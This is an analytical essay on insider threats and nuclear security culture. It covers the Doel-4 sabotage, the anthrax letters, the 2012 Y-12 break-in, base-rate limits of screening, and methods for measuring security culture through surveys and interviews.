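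In *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, a training lecture that updates the 2014 guide, Bunn and Sagan (2018) use the case of Chelsea Manning to illustrate the danger of neglected grievances. Manning, a US Army analyst who leaked a large collection of classified files, had to be restrained by colleagues after a superior told her that she would lose her weekly day off for lateness. She began downloading files three weeks later. The timing suggests that the grievance may have contributed, but Manning later told a court that she wanted to start a public debate about the wars, and an organisation cannot resolve that kind of objection by treating staff better. The 2014 guide recommends complaint procedures that lead to action, praise for good work, and dealing with bullying bosses. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how much a grievance raises the chance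 of something as serious as nuclear theft.

Staff do not always follow security rules, though managers often assume they do. Bunn visited a Russian institute where people leaving a vault of weapons-grade material had to pass through two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian. On Thursdays a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the American monitor. Staff switched it off on those days and relied on the less sensitive Russian one, so every employee knew that a theft was less likely to be detected on a Thursday.

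Rewarding good results on security tests can encourage cheating. In 2004 the US Department of Energy's inspector general found that Wackenhut, the company guarding the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, had cheated in mock attacks for years. Managers told the guards beforehand which buildings would be targeted and how many attackers to expect. Some guards disabled the sensors that recorded laser hits, so the attackers could not "kill" them. The company had earned top scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. A test is therefore good evidence only if the people who benefit from the result do not control it.

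The last main mistake is relying on a single measure. Organisations put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them. In one study, researchers tested 120 types of seal and found a way to defeat every one without being detected by the usual inspection. This took about five minutes on average, with materials from a hardware shop. A Livermore expert carried a test sample through a radiation monitor undetected three times out of five, although its makers were confident it would catch him. These are the strongest results in the guide, because they come from testing the equipment rather than looking back at a crime.

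### The Doel-4 turbine

On 5 August 2014 the Doel-4 reactor near Antwerp shut down automatically. According to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*, someone had manually opened a valve meant to drain the turbine's lubricating oil into a reserve tank in case of fire. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reported that about 65,000 litres drained away in 37 minutes. The turbine ran dry and its shaft seized, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and Bunn and Sagan think the saboteur did not intend to release radiation.

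World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported that within a week the regulator suspected a deliberate act by a worker. Six hundred people worked on the repair, and the reactor restarted on 19 December. An early estimate put the repairs at €30 million. By 2019 the figure was more than €100 million, according to Galindo's *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*. Bunn and Sagan put the damage at about $200 million.

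Investigators concluded that the culprit was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, but they could not narrow it down much further. No camera covered the valve, the badge system was poor, and the plant had no two-person rule for sensitive areas until after the sabotage. A witness described a white man in dark clothes and glasses, or perhaps safety goggles. Five years later police published a composite portrait, and dozens of people called in tips. The investigating magistrate closed the inquiry after seven years without charging anyone, though the federal prosecutor still had objections against certain people to consider.

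On the public evidence, then, colleagues saw only one man, whom nobody could name. His presence was not a warning, because many people had reason to be there and a person in goggles near a turbine looks like someone doing his job. Investigators also found locks filled with glue and pumps that someone had shut down. The Brussels Times does not say when this happened, so it could have been part of the attack that day or, if staff had noticed it before August, a serious warning that the plant ignored. Doel-4 is therefore a poor example of ignored warning signs, but a good example of a plant that had made it easy to act unseen.

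Accounts of the sabotage often also mention Ilyass Boughalab, who had access to a sensitive part of the same reactor. He passed a security check in 2009, left in late 2012 to fight with terrorists in Syria, and was reportedly killed there. A Belgian court later convicted him of belonging to a terrorist group. His case shows how quickly a security check can go out of date. However, he left the country well before the sabotage, and no public evidence connects him to it.

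*Doel 4*, a statement by the plant's operator, Electrabel, says the company afterwards installed many more cameras, put extra locks on major equipment, closed some areas to staff and tightened access controls. It also gave all staff further briefing on security culture. The cameras would probably have helped more than the briefing in identifying the man at the valve.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

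In autumn 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, someone posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Twenty-two people contracted anthrax and five died. The letters read "Death to America" and praised Allah. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court has tested the evidence. Bunn and Sagan treat his guilt as the most likely explanation.

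On that reading, Ivins wanted people to take anthrax more seriously and did not support al Qaeda. He had helped develop a controversial vaccine, from which he received patent fees, and an attack would make his work more important, attract money to the field and perhaps impress a woman he worked with. Bunn and Sagan argue that he probably did not mean to kill many people, since someone with his skills could have killed far more. A programme that looked for sympathy with terrorists would have missed him, and one that asked whether staff believed in the threat might have too, because he believed in it and wanted everyone else to.

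Several people had seen signs of danger, according to the 2018 lecture, and each sign failed to count for a different reason.

- His therapists thought he was highly dangerous, but nobody responsible for his access reviewed their records.
- Ivins himself complained about his own dangerous paranoia, and nobody reported it.
- His subordinates did report bizarre behaviour and said that they were afraid of him, but their superiors took no action.
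- He had been eccentric for so long that colleagues had stopped noticing. Bunn and Sagan say this "immunized" the laboratory against concern.

The subordinates' complaint is the most useful of these for understanding security culture, because it came from people who worked with him and reached someone who could have acted. The therapists' opinion is harder to use, because an employer who reads psychiatric records may discourage staff from seeking treatment. PERSEREC's researchers warn that most mental health conditions pose no security risk and that stigma leads people to hide them. The pattern is also easier to see now than it was before the letters, when a manager would have had one complaint about an odd but productive scientist, and probably similar complaints about others who never harmed anyone.

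### Businesses that expect theft

Unlike elite laboratories, casinos and drug makers assume that some employees will steal, and their managers design security accordingly. Their goods are easy to sell, and they do catch employees stealing. In 2013 Matthew Bunn and Kathryn Glynn of Harvard University published a study of what nuclear plants could learn from these two industries. According to Camp and Williams, in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, Bunn and Glynn asked security managers in both industries structured questions under six headings and reviewed the existing literature. Bunn and Glynn made nine recommendations, which range from constant video surveillance to winning employees' support for the rules.

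The comparison with casinos works well for staff attitudes. A dealer working under a camera need not take it as an accusation, because the camera covers everyone. If Doel-4 had used cameras the same way in its turbine hall, managers would not have needed to distrust anyone in particular.

The comparison is less useful for deciding how much loss to accept. Bunn and Glynn point out that a business can decide that preventing small thefts costs more than the thefts, while a nuclear plant cannot accept the loss of even a little plutonium. Casinos can also learn from frequent thefts. If losses at one table fall after a casino moves a camera, its managers have some evidence that the change worked, whereas a nuclear plant may wait decades for its first theft. The study records what security managers do and recommend, but it does not measure whether companies that follow the nine practices lose less.

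### Case collections

To get beyond single stories, Camp and Williams asked the same questions about ten spies and seven insiders at nuclear or radiological sites. They recorded each person's position and motive, how the person reached the decision and gained access, how readily colleagues reported concerns, which protective measures worked or failed, and how the investigation went. The nuclear cases came from an earlier collection by King's College London and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

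| Case | What the insider did | What colleagues knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smirnov, Luch, Russia | Stole highly enriched uranium | Apparently nothing | Chance arrest |
| Dale, fuel plant, North Carolina | Stole uranium oxide | Saw him there outside his shift and did not question it | FBI investigation |
| Group at Elektrokhimpribor, Russia | Diverted valuable isotopes | Knew and excused it, as a way to make money | Investigators noticed expensive houses and cars |
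| Wilkinson, Koeberg, South Africa | Planted mines in an unfinished reactor | Saw drunkenness at work and did not report it | The African National Congress claimed responsibility |
| Kalinovsky, Mayak, Russia | Disguised radioactive exports | Falsified forms on his orders | Customs officials noticed the radiation levels |
| Unknown, Doel-4, Belgium | Drained the turbine's oil | Unknown | The turbine failed |
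| Maestas, Los Alamos, United States | Tried to take gold contaminated with plutonium | Apparently nothing | Radiation monitor at the exit |

Money was a motive in seven of the ten spy cases and five of the seven nuclear ones. The sums could be small. David Learned Dale, a temporary worker whose contract was ending, hoped to take his girlfriend out to dinner with the money. Most of the insiders and spies used access they already had for their work, so software that flags unusual behaviour may miss them. Access controls failed in three of the nuclear cases, and in two the site had no working two-person rule.

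Camp and Williams conclude that none of the seven nuclear sites had a strong reporting culture. Their table supports this for four of the sites. At two others, there is no evidence that colleagues knew anything they could have reported, and the entry for the seventh, Doel-4, is "unknown".

A collection of completed crimes also leaves out most of the occasions on which reporting worked. If a colleague reports a worrying technician early and a manager moves him to other work, no theft takes place and the case never enters the collection. So the fact that none of the seven cases came out because a colleague spoke up doesn't show that reporting fails. The spy cases are also a selective sample, because Camp and Williams chose them with counterintelligence professionals to show a range of lessons. "Seven out of ten" describes those ten spies and is not a rate for spies in general.

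CERT, a cyber security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected cases of computer crime by insiders. Bunn and Sagan quote its 2008 study of sabotage in critical industries such as energy and finance, by Andrew Moore, Dawn Cappelli and Randall Trzeciak, but don't give the number of cases. In 92 per cent of the cases, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion. In 97 per cent, colleagues or supervisors had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand and the organisation had ignored it. Many of the attackers had created secret ways into the system.

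In 2015, findings like these led Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers to describe a "critical path" to an insider attack. It begins with a personal predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules or serious trouble getting on with others. Stress follows, at work or at home, and then behaviour that worries colleagues. The organisation ignores the behaviour or punishes the person in a way that deepens their grievance, and the person attacks.

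Ivins fits every step, and so does Glenn Michael Souther, a US Navy photographer who spied for the Soviet Union in the 1980s and is one of Camp and Williams's ten. Souther had a criminal record, resented how the navy treated enlisted men, worked at odd hours and gave expensive presents. His former wife told the navy in 1982 that he was a spy, but investigators did not take her seriously, and he escaped to the Soviet Union in 1986. The path is useful to managers because it shows them several points at which they could help someone, and the last is entirely under their control. It is much less useful for prediction, because the steps are broad enough that a biographer could fit them to most unhappy employees, and the model includes no estimate of how many people go through the first four and then do nothing.

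PERSEREC's larger collection covers more than 70 years and includes some spies' own views of the clearance system. People with top secret clearances faced a new investigation every five years, with little monitoring in between. Some convicted spies said they had seen the interval as an opportunity and planned to leave their jobs before the next investigation. A related PERSEREC study of people who removed sensitive material found that 73 per cent used no technology to get it out. They usually put it in a bag or under their clothes, and eleven memorised it. An employee could memorise the idea behind a new training method, but not an AI model's weights.

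### What a warning sign is worth

The CERT figure of 97 per cent is the share of attackers who had worried their colleagues, but a manager needs to know what share of the people who worry their colleagues are attackers. To work that out, researchers would need a comparison group of employees who did no harm, and would have to search their pasts as thoroughly as police search a saboteur's. Case collections almost never include such a group. For example, an organisation might have 10,000 staff, of whom 5 will attack. If colleagues have at some time worried about a fifth of the harmless staff, about 2,000 people have caused concern, and only about 1 in 400 of them is an attacker.

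A better screen improves the odds, but not as much as its accuracy suggests. If a screen of the same 10,000 staff catches 80 per cent of the 5 malicious insiders and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of everyone else, it finds 4 of the 5 but also flags about 200 of the 9,995 innocent employees. The organisation then has a list of about 204 people, of whom 4 are malicious.

The list is still useful, because a person on it has about a 1 in 50 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 2,000 for a person picked at random. A second check of the same quality would cut the list to roughly 3 malicious people and 4 innocent ones if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. They often wouldn't be, because an odd manner that worries one interviewer is likely to worry the next, especially if the second interviewer knows that the first check flagged the person.

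Real spies are much rarer than this. PERSEREC's researchers compare about 200 convictions with the more than 20 million people who have held US security clearances, a rate of about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the same screen would flag about 2,500 innocent people for every spy it caught. Convictions leave out spies who were never caught, but even if there were ten times as many spies, the screen would still flag about 250 innocent people for each one it caught.

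An organisation that dismisses everyone on such a list will mostly punish innocent people, and their colleagues will learn not to report anyone. PERSEREC's researchers recommend following up quickly, without assumptions, and involving a psychologist and personnel staff as well as security officers. Their example is an employee with slurred speech and an unsteady walk, who may be drunk or a diabetic with low blood sugar. Either way, someone should check on him straight away.

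Cameras, two-person rules and exit searches avoid much of this difficulty because they apply to everyone. The exit monitor at Los Alamos caught Alex Maestas with the gold without anyone having to suspect him first.

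## The Y-12 break-in as a study of complacency

Alarms and monitors still need someone to respond when they go off. On 28 July 2012, three peace protesters cut through four fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, setting off alarms on the way. They reached the outer wall of the building where the United States stores most of its weapons-grade uranium. The protesters were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun with a heart condition; Greg Boertje-Obed, a house painter; and Michael Walli. Guards at the same plant had cheated in mock attacks a decade earlier.

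Most of the public detail about the break-in comes from two reviews. Gregory Friedman, the Energy Department's Inspector General, published *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) a month after it happened. Norman Augustine, a retired head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, spent about two months on a wider review and sent the Energy Secretary his findings in a letter that December. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, obtained the letter and quoted from it in *Experts*.

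### The night of the break-in

The protesters came from the north, over a partly wooded ridge. According to a special agent's account in Oak Ridge Today's *Special agent says Y-12 intruders entered from north, cut fences, activated alarms* (2012), they walked about 600 metres from a boundary fence, across a road that employees often used, to the first fence fitted with sensors. They had planned the route with Google Maps and carried a $25 bolt cutter, Truthdig reported. Rice later said that they had never really expected to get past that fence, which they assumed was electrified, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It wasn't, and they cut a hole and crawled through.

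The guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off. An officer posted inside the uranium building checked the area with a camera that could swivel and zoom. The rules allowed this only if the camera was locked in position, partly because an intruder can see which way a moving camera is pointing. Two of the protesters were already through the outermost sensor fence and cutting the next one. The camera picked them up, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the gun port or the viewing glass. A fixed camera that should have covered the spot had been out of service for about six months.

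Once through the last fence, the protesters spray-painted slogans on the building, poured human blood on it and hammered at the wall. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. William Tobey, a former senior official at the agency that oversees Y-12, wrote in a brief for the Stanley Foundation that the protesters had about 20 minutes at the building and more than an hour and 20 minutes on the site.

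The exact times are uncertain. Truthdig reports that the protesters were through the last fence by 4:29 a.m., while the Bulletin reports that guards responded at around 4:30, which would have left the protesters almost no time at the wall. The Inspector General's public report gives no clock times. The guards had also dispatched people by mobile phone instead of the recorded radio system, so investigators had no complete record of who said what and when.

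The first officer to arrive, Kirk Garland, told investigators that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle and "surrendered". He stayed inside briefly to take a call from his supervisor. When he got out, he did not draw his weapon or keep it out of their reach, and he let them wander and take things from their backpacks. His supervisor then arrived and secured the scene, the site went into lockdown, and the Inspector General's agents made the arrests.

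Augustine saw little reason why a well-armed group could not have followed the protesters in. The break-in tested the fences, the alarms and the guards' response. It did not show that such a group could have stolen uranium, because the protesters never got inside the building.

### Why ignoring the alarms felt right

Wildlife or wind usually set off the alarms at Y-12. At *Nuclear Security* (2013), a House Armed Services Committee hearing on the break-in, Representative Jim Cooper said the system produced hundreds of false alarms a day. Augustine wrote that the rate was higher "by orders of magnitude" than any he had encountered before, and that people at the site accepted it as a fact of life.

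Suppose a site has 100 false alarms a day and one real intrusion in ten years. Then about one alarm in 365,000 is real, and a guard who treats every alarm as false will be wrong on only one day in those ten years. Each shift without an intrusion reinforces the habit, which psychologists have also studied in laboratory work on rare targets.

Ignoring an alarm is still not worth the risk, because a real theft would be so costly. Cooper put the cost of a guard at about $175,000 a year, so a five-minute check costs about $7. If missing a real thief would cost $1 billion, the expected loss from ignoring one alarm is about $2,700. But guards never experience that average loss. Each time they check an alarm and find a deer, they have a little less patience for the next one.

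Better sensors would only partly solve this. If the plant cut false alarms to 10 a day, guards would have more time to check each alarm, but only one in 36,500 would be real. Mock intrusions would change the odds more. Even without better sensors, one unannounced test a month would mean that about one alarm in 3,000 needed a response, and supervisors would soon learn which guards were not checking.

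### Broken cameras and unannounced workers

Working cameras make alarms easy to check, so the broken cameras at Y-12 made its false alarms more harmful. Twenty per cent of the plant's cameras were not working that night, according to a commentary quoted in Schneier's *Human and Technology Failures in Nuclear Facilities*. Y-12 had classified its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", which allowed repairs to wait. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, classified its cameras as critical. The Energy Department required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but a senior contractor official at Y-12 gave the Inspector General a figure of 5 to 10 days and later admitted that this was only a goal.

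Staff tested the equipment, but they checked only that a device was sending a signal, not that all its features worked. One feature, which the public report does not identify, was broken, and nobody could tell the investigators for how long. If it had worked, it would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the sensor zone.

When a device failed, the plant relied on a substitute, such as sending an officer to check each alarm. This is reasonable for a night or two, but at Y-12 the substitutes could become permanent, and they depended on guards who had learned that they would usually find nothing. Guards also started their shifts without being told which equipment was broken, and often found out only when they tried to use it.

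The guards had some reason to think the hammering was maintenance. They told investigators that workers often turned up in the dark without warning. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons plants, questioned this. The office that supervised plant shifts confirmed that roofers and repair crews worked early in the morning, but said that the guard company took part in approving such work. The Inspector General could not reconcile the two accounts. In either case, a guard could have checked by looking through the viewing glass.

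### Two contractors and a distant headquarters

One company, B&W Y-12, ran the plant and its cameras and sensors. Another, WSI Oak Ridge, employed the guards, who therefore depended on equipment that their own employer could not repair. During an $85 million programme to install security technology, WSI raised many concerns and recommended delaying some parts. B&W's project manager decided that many of these concerns could wait. B&W also moved maintenance workers to the installation without hiring more, so the list of broken equipment grew.

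Federal officials knew about the faults because they and the contractors received a daily report of degraded equipment, but nobody worked out what the faults together meant for security. The officials told the Inspector General that they could not make the contractor repair equipment as long as it had identified the problem and put a substitute in place. This belief followed reforms in 2009 and 2010 meant to free contractors from "excessive federal oversight", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). A task force set up after the break-in called the result an "eyes on, hands off" approach.

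Meanwhile, headquarters received favourable accounts of security at the site. The site's quarterly reports drew on the contractors' assessments of themselves, and NNSA used those reports to give the contractors high ratings. A federal assessment in May 2012, two months before the break-in, found a high probability of detecting intruders. However, it covered only the alarm system, which can detect an intruder and still fail if guards assume that a deer set it off.

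Classified reports had accurately warned of broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards nearly two years before the break-in, according to a Washington Post article that Oak Ridge Today cites. Neile Miller, NNSA's acting head after the break-in, said the agency had run the system in a certain way for a long time without "really thinking about whether it was working or not".

### Normalisation of deviance

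The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, engineers had found unexpected damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The shuttle returned safely each time, and the engineers came to treat more and more damage as acceptable. Vaughan argued that they mostly followed NASA's rules in doing so.

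The idea fits the false alarms and the broken cameras well. Nobody at Y-12 decided that the guards should ignore alarms or that a camera could stay broken for six months. Each day without an intrusion made these lapses seem a little more normal, and a newcomer would have learned them from colleagues as the usual way to work.

It fits other parts of the case less well. NASA's engineers analysed the damaged seals and gave reasons for flying again, whereas B&W had not analysed how the repair backlog affected security. Several guards also broke written rules, though some had misunderstood them. Garland's behaviour after he met the protesters looks more like poor training for a rare event than a standard that had gradually slipped. Security also has to contend with people who look for weaknesses. A thief who learned that guards ignored alarms could set off a few dozen before the real attempt.

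### What happened afterwards

NNSA halted nuclear operations at the plant, and the staff moved the uranium into vaults. The Arms Control Association reported that operations could resume on 15 August and that many top managers had left by then, including the president of B&W Y-12. All employees had to take a refresher course on security. Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours of the break-in and soon repaired the one that had been out of service for six months. WSI dropped a plan to cut 70 guards but then lost its contract, and B&W took over the guard force. In January 2013 NNSA awarded the contract to run both Y-12 and Pantex to a new group led by Bechtel and Lockheed Martin.

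Garland lost his job within two weeks. In *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, POGO defended him as the guard who had apprehended the protesters. Seven months after the break-in, the chairman of the Armed Services hearing complained that only a few guards had been fired, while federal officials had moved to other posts or retired. He contrasted this with the Air Force, whose civilian and military heads lost their jobs after nuclear security failures in 2007 and 2008. Donald Alston, a retired general who reviewed Y-12 alongside Augustine, had worked on the Air Force's problem. He testified that months of hard work there had satisfied no one until those two left, but he doubted that dismissals alone would have fixed the Energy Department.

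The repairs seem to have lasted for at least a year. In a 2013 guest column for Oak Ridge Today, *Y-12 wants to have best security in nation's nuclear weapons enterprise*, a Y-12 representative wrote that false alarms had fallen dramatically, the backlog of repairs to the most critical systems was gone, and staff usually fixed important equipment within hours. This is the site's own account, and its self-assessments had been wrong before. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* reported that the Inspector General, in *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), found that the plant had spent more than $50 million on upgrades but still had no comprehensive way to manage its security systems.

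Attitudes received less attention than equipment. In *The All-Too-Human Reason Nuclear Material Isn't Secure Enough* (Defense One, 2016), Tobey argued that the government had corrected the failures at Y-12 but that the complacency behind them persisted. In a 2019 study, Bunn, Roth and Tobey listed targeted programmes to strengthen security culture among the steps that the United States urged on other countries but was not taking itself.

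### Was culture the root cause?

Augustine wrote that the fundamental problem at Y-12 was "a pervasive culture of tolerating the intolerable and accepting the unacceptable". The Inspector General was more cautious. He described unjustified confidence that "may have led to a sense of complacency", and attributed the view that Y-12 had a culture problem to "some observers".

Lack of money is a plausible rival explanation. In December 2011 NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget, and WSI then ended nightly interior patrols and reduced roving ones. NNSA had also dropped plans for an extra barrier around the uranium building, which might have delayed or stopped the protesters. Several officials blamed the budget for that decision, though one said the building was strong enough without the barrier. POGO (2006) had already claimed that the department would not pay for the 300 more guards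 Y-12 executives said they needed. Yet the plant planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012, and it was able to repair the camera soon after the break-in.

Maintenance rules and contract design explain more of the failure than complacency does. Pantex belonged to the same agency but treated cameras as critical, and it needed federal approval to replace a broken device with a guard. This suggests Y-12 could have avoided the six-month outage by classifying its cameras as critical and requiring the same approval, without first changing anyone's beliefs. NNSA officials said that similar sites generally started critical repairs within 24 hours, but the Inspector General did not verify this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) also blamed private contractors, hollow audits and the American preference for automated security.

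Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply that managers chose those rules and contracts, and that the problems outlasted earlier reforms. Reviewers found much the same faults in 1999, 2002 and 2005, even though Congress created NNSA during that period to deal with them. But those reviewers also blamed unclear accountability and excessive bureaucracy, so the recurrence of the faults doesn't show that attitudes caused them.

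Culture is most convincing as an explanation for failures that would have cost nothing to avoid. Budget cuts do not explain, for example, why an officer did not look through the viewing glass. An incident during the follow-up inspection also suggests a problem of culture. An inspector found a copy of a security knowledge test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before some of the guards were due to take it. The Inspector General later confirmed that the test, with its answers, had gone to the people it was meant to assess. Guard company staff said that nobody had intended to cheat, which he found hard to believe. They may have been afraid of losing their jobs or their contract, but even while the cameras were being repaired and the whole department was watching, they treated the test as something to pass rather than a check of what the guards knew.

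## What surveys show about security culture and rule-following

An organisation can use surveys and interviews to ask about security before anything goes wrong, whereas investigators could study Y-12 only after the protesters had broken in. Some surveys measure the culture of a single workplace, while others try to explain why employees in general follow or break security rules. Both kinds depend on people describing themselves honestly.

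### The IAEA's self-assessment method

In a self-assessment, an organisation measures its own security culture through surveys, interviews, document reviews and observation. The IAEA published its method for doing this in 2017. Khripunov and Speicher report in *Nuclear Security Culture as a Tool to Address Insider Threat* that organisations in Indonesia, Bulgaria and Malaysia had already used a draft of the method.

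The head of the organisation first tells staff why the assessment is happening and how managers will use the results. A team from several departments then trains in the method, with an outside expert to help in the first few rounds. The IAEA wants participation to be voluntary and answers confidential, because it thinks people will not be frank otherwise.

The team first chooses its indicators, which are signs of a strong or weak culture. Khripunov and Speicher count more than 300 in the draft, far too many for one questionnaire. For an assessment focused on insiders, they would use indicators from six areas: checks on trustworthiness, the work environment, adherence to procedures, training, vigilance and personal accountability. A team can also write its own indicators. The IAEA advises teams to choose indicators that are hard to manipulate and that different groups of staff will understand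 in the same way.

For the survey, the team turns each indicator into a statement that staff rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One of Khripunov and Speicher's sample indicators covers several qualities of the security instructions, including whether they are clear and whether they are current. An employee who finds them clear but out of date cannot give a single answer, so the team has to split the statement into several. The IAEA recommends trying the questionnaire on 12 to 15 people first. It also asks anyone who chooses the middle of the scale to explain why.

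Researchers use interviews to explore the reasons behind survey answers. An interviewer might begin by asking what the person does to maintain security, then follow up on the reply. In a focus group, employees respond to each other, which can help people who have never thought much about security form a view.

The team can review documents to compare what managers have written with what staff do. Incident reports are especially useful because a breach that recurs after several "corrective actions" suggests that the organisation is not learning. Team members also watch shift changes, drills and meetings, and note, for example, whether anyone questions an assumption about risk. People behave differently when they are being watched, so in the IAEA's view, observations recorded before a well-publicised assessment are often more reliable than those made during it.

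The analysis combines these sources. In one of the IAEA's worked examples, many employees agree that "Security is a clearly recognized value in the organization", and many others disagree. The team considers four explanations: security staff and other staff see things differently, new recruits have not yet absorbed the culture, senior managers set a bad example, or senior managers' messages are not reaching staff. After more interviews, it rules out the first two. One possible cause is a tradition of exempting senior staff and important visitors from tedious checks, which gives everyone else the impression that the checks do not matter much.

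A survey alone would have shown the disagreement but not the exemption. Still, the IAEA lets a team accept an explanation that seems reasonable and fits the available evidence, and usually more than one does. A better test would be to end the exemptions in one building and see whether the survey answers there changed.

The assessment team reports its conclusions in three colours: red for serious problems, yellow for weaknesses and green for strengths. The IAEA avoids precise scores because it thinks they could mislead. It also lists praise from the team as one cause of complacency, so a green result may make an organisation less careful.

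### What a rise from 62 to 84 means

Other surveys do produce a single score. WINS offers an employee attitude survey, and the British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) developed a tool called SeCuRE. The best-known result from a nuclear organisation comes from a CPNI survey at Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory. *Assessing and Enhancing the Security Culture of an Organisation*, a set of conference slides by Davison, Gregory and colleagues, reports that the laboratory's employees gave it an average score of 62 ("moderate") in 2013 and 84 ("high") in 2017. The slides don't give the number of respondents or the top of the scale, which is presumably 100.

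The laboratory's programme included a clear-desk policy, weekly themes, outside briefings and security training. Davison and colleagues write that these activities "appear to be positively affecting" the culture. They may well be right, but the two scores could also have other explanations.

Luck is a poor explanation for the 22-point rise. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about 20 points and 100 people answered each time, chance alone would usually move the average by about 3 points between surveys. The rise is far too large for that, and it would still be unlikely with only ten respondents.

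A more plausible explanation is that different people answered. For example, a laboratory might have 100 keen employees who would score its security culture at 90 and 100 sceptical ones who would score it at 50. If everyone answers, the average is 70. If all the keen employees but only 25 of the sceptical ones answer the next survey, the average rises to 82 although nobody has changed their mind. This is hard to avoid when participation is voluntary, so survey reports should give the response rate alongside the score.

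Staff may also have learned which answers were expected, because CPNI wrote the survey questions and also supplied campaign material to the laboratory, including some of its posters. An employee who has read a poster about reporting suspicious behaviour will probably know how to answer a question about it, but her answer doesn't show that she would report a colleague.

The comparison also lacks a second laboratory without such a programme. British nuclear security changed in other ways during those years. By 2017 the regulator was moving from prescribing security measures to requiring each operator to justify its own. If scores rose at every site, the clear-desk policy would explain less of the laboratory's improvement.

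Even a genuine change in attitudes would not prove that the laboratory had become harder to rob. Davison and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the link between security culture and security performance "needs further work". The evidence is slightly stronger in nuclear safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, says that scores on its safety survey, the *Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, can predict how employees, contractors and its own inspectors rate a site's safety performance. The inspectors' ratings are the strongest evidence, because employees who like their workplace may give it high marks on both the survey and its safety performance. ONR still advises organisations to use the survey only alongside other data.

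The laboratory, now called UKNNL, has continued to measure its security culture. In a policy statement signed in May 2025, it commits to using SeCuRE, which now belongs to CPNI's successor, to compare its culture with that of similar industries (UKNNL, 2025). It could check whether the scores reflect actual security by comparing its departments' scores with the results of unannounced tests.

### What interviews at British nuclear sites found

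Interviews can help explain a survey score. *Exploring the human dimension of nuclear security* (Hobbs and Moran, 2022) draws on 43 interviews at organisations run by Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for cleaning up old nuclear sites. The interviewees worked at places ranging from power plants to stores for low-level waste, in jobs ranging from security to finance.

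The clearest finding is that technical, operational and managerial staff had a far more abstract idea of the threat, especially from insiders, than security staff did (Alvira, 2022, *Re-emphasizing the Human Factor in Nuclear Security*). This matters because the coworkers best placed to notice an insider usually work outside the security department.

Some of the difference is expected, because security staff see reports that others do not and their jobs depend on taking threats seriously. A finance officer may have an abstract idea of the insider threat and still lock her screen and report a stranger. The interviews therefore show a gap in understanding, but observation or testing would be needed to show how much it affects behaviour.

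*Strengthening Global Nuclear Security*, King's College London's account of its researchers' influence, lists two other problems from the same study: secrecy around security at these organisations, and some leadership practices that unintentionally caused security problems. The secrecy and the gap in understanding may well be connected, since staff who never hear about an incident have little basis for a concrete belief. Hobbs and Moran recommend sharing more information about incidents and asking employees at all levels to help design security measures, instead of simply issuing rules.

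The Decommissioning Authority funded the study and sent its findings to 14 companies and subsidiaries. It also adopted the interview method for later assessments because interviews helped explain why employees act as they do. Interviews are reasonable for that purpose but less suitable for estimating how common an attitude is, particularly when 43 people represent a large and varied group of organisations.

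For *Nuclear Security Culture in Practice* (2021), Dewey, Foster and colleagues interviewed more than 20 practitioners at four British nuclear companies. They found that people could see security as an unnecessary expense or an obstacle to the company's real business, particularly where nothing serious had ever gone wrong. Past experience also affected which threats people thought about. At International Nuclear Services, which shipped nuclear material, staff from the maritime industry tended to think of crime and piracy, while staff from remote nuclear sites might never have experienced a serious incident.

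The shipping company rewrote its security plan with groups of about five to ten employees from across the business. Crews also had a say in new equipment. A trial showed that a device planned for a ship's bridge would seriously interfere with running the ship, so the company redesigned it. Without the trial, the crew would have had to either work around the device or run the ship badly.

The company also replaced its afternoon briefings with 30-minute lunchtime sessions, because staff had complained that the briefings were too long and few people came. More than 80 per cent of staff completed a ten-minute video and quiz on noticing and reporting odd behaviour. These figures show that people will sit through short training, but they do not show whether people learn more from it. The account also comes largely from company employees, and the company's successor belonged to the consortium behind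 the handbook. But the story of the ship's bridge is persuasive because it includes a mistake and describes how the company found it.

### Three theories of why people follow rules

Information security researchers have studied rule-following in many more workplaces, mostly ordinary companies where the rules cover passwords, email and files. They have borrowed most of their theories from psychology and criminology.

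An engineer might have to send a drawing to a contractor by five o'clock. The rules require her to use an approved transfer system, but setting up an account for the contractor takes a day, so she sends the drawing from her personal email.

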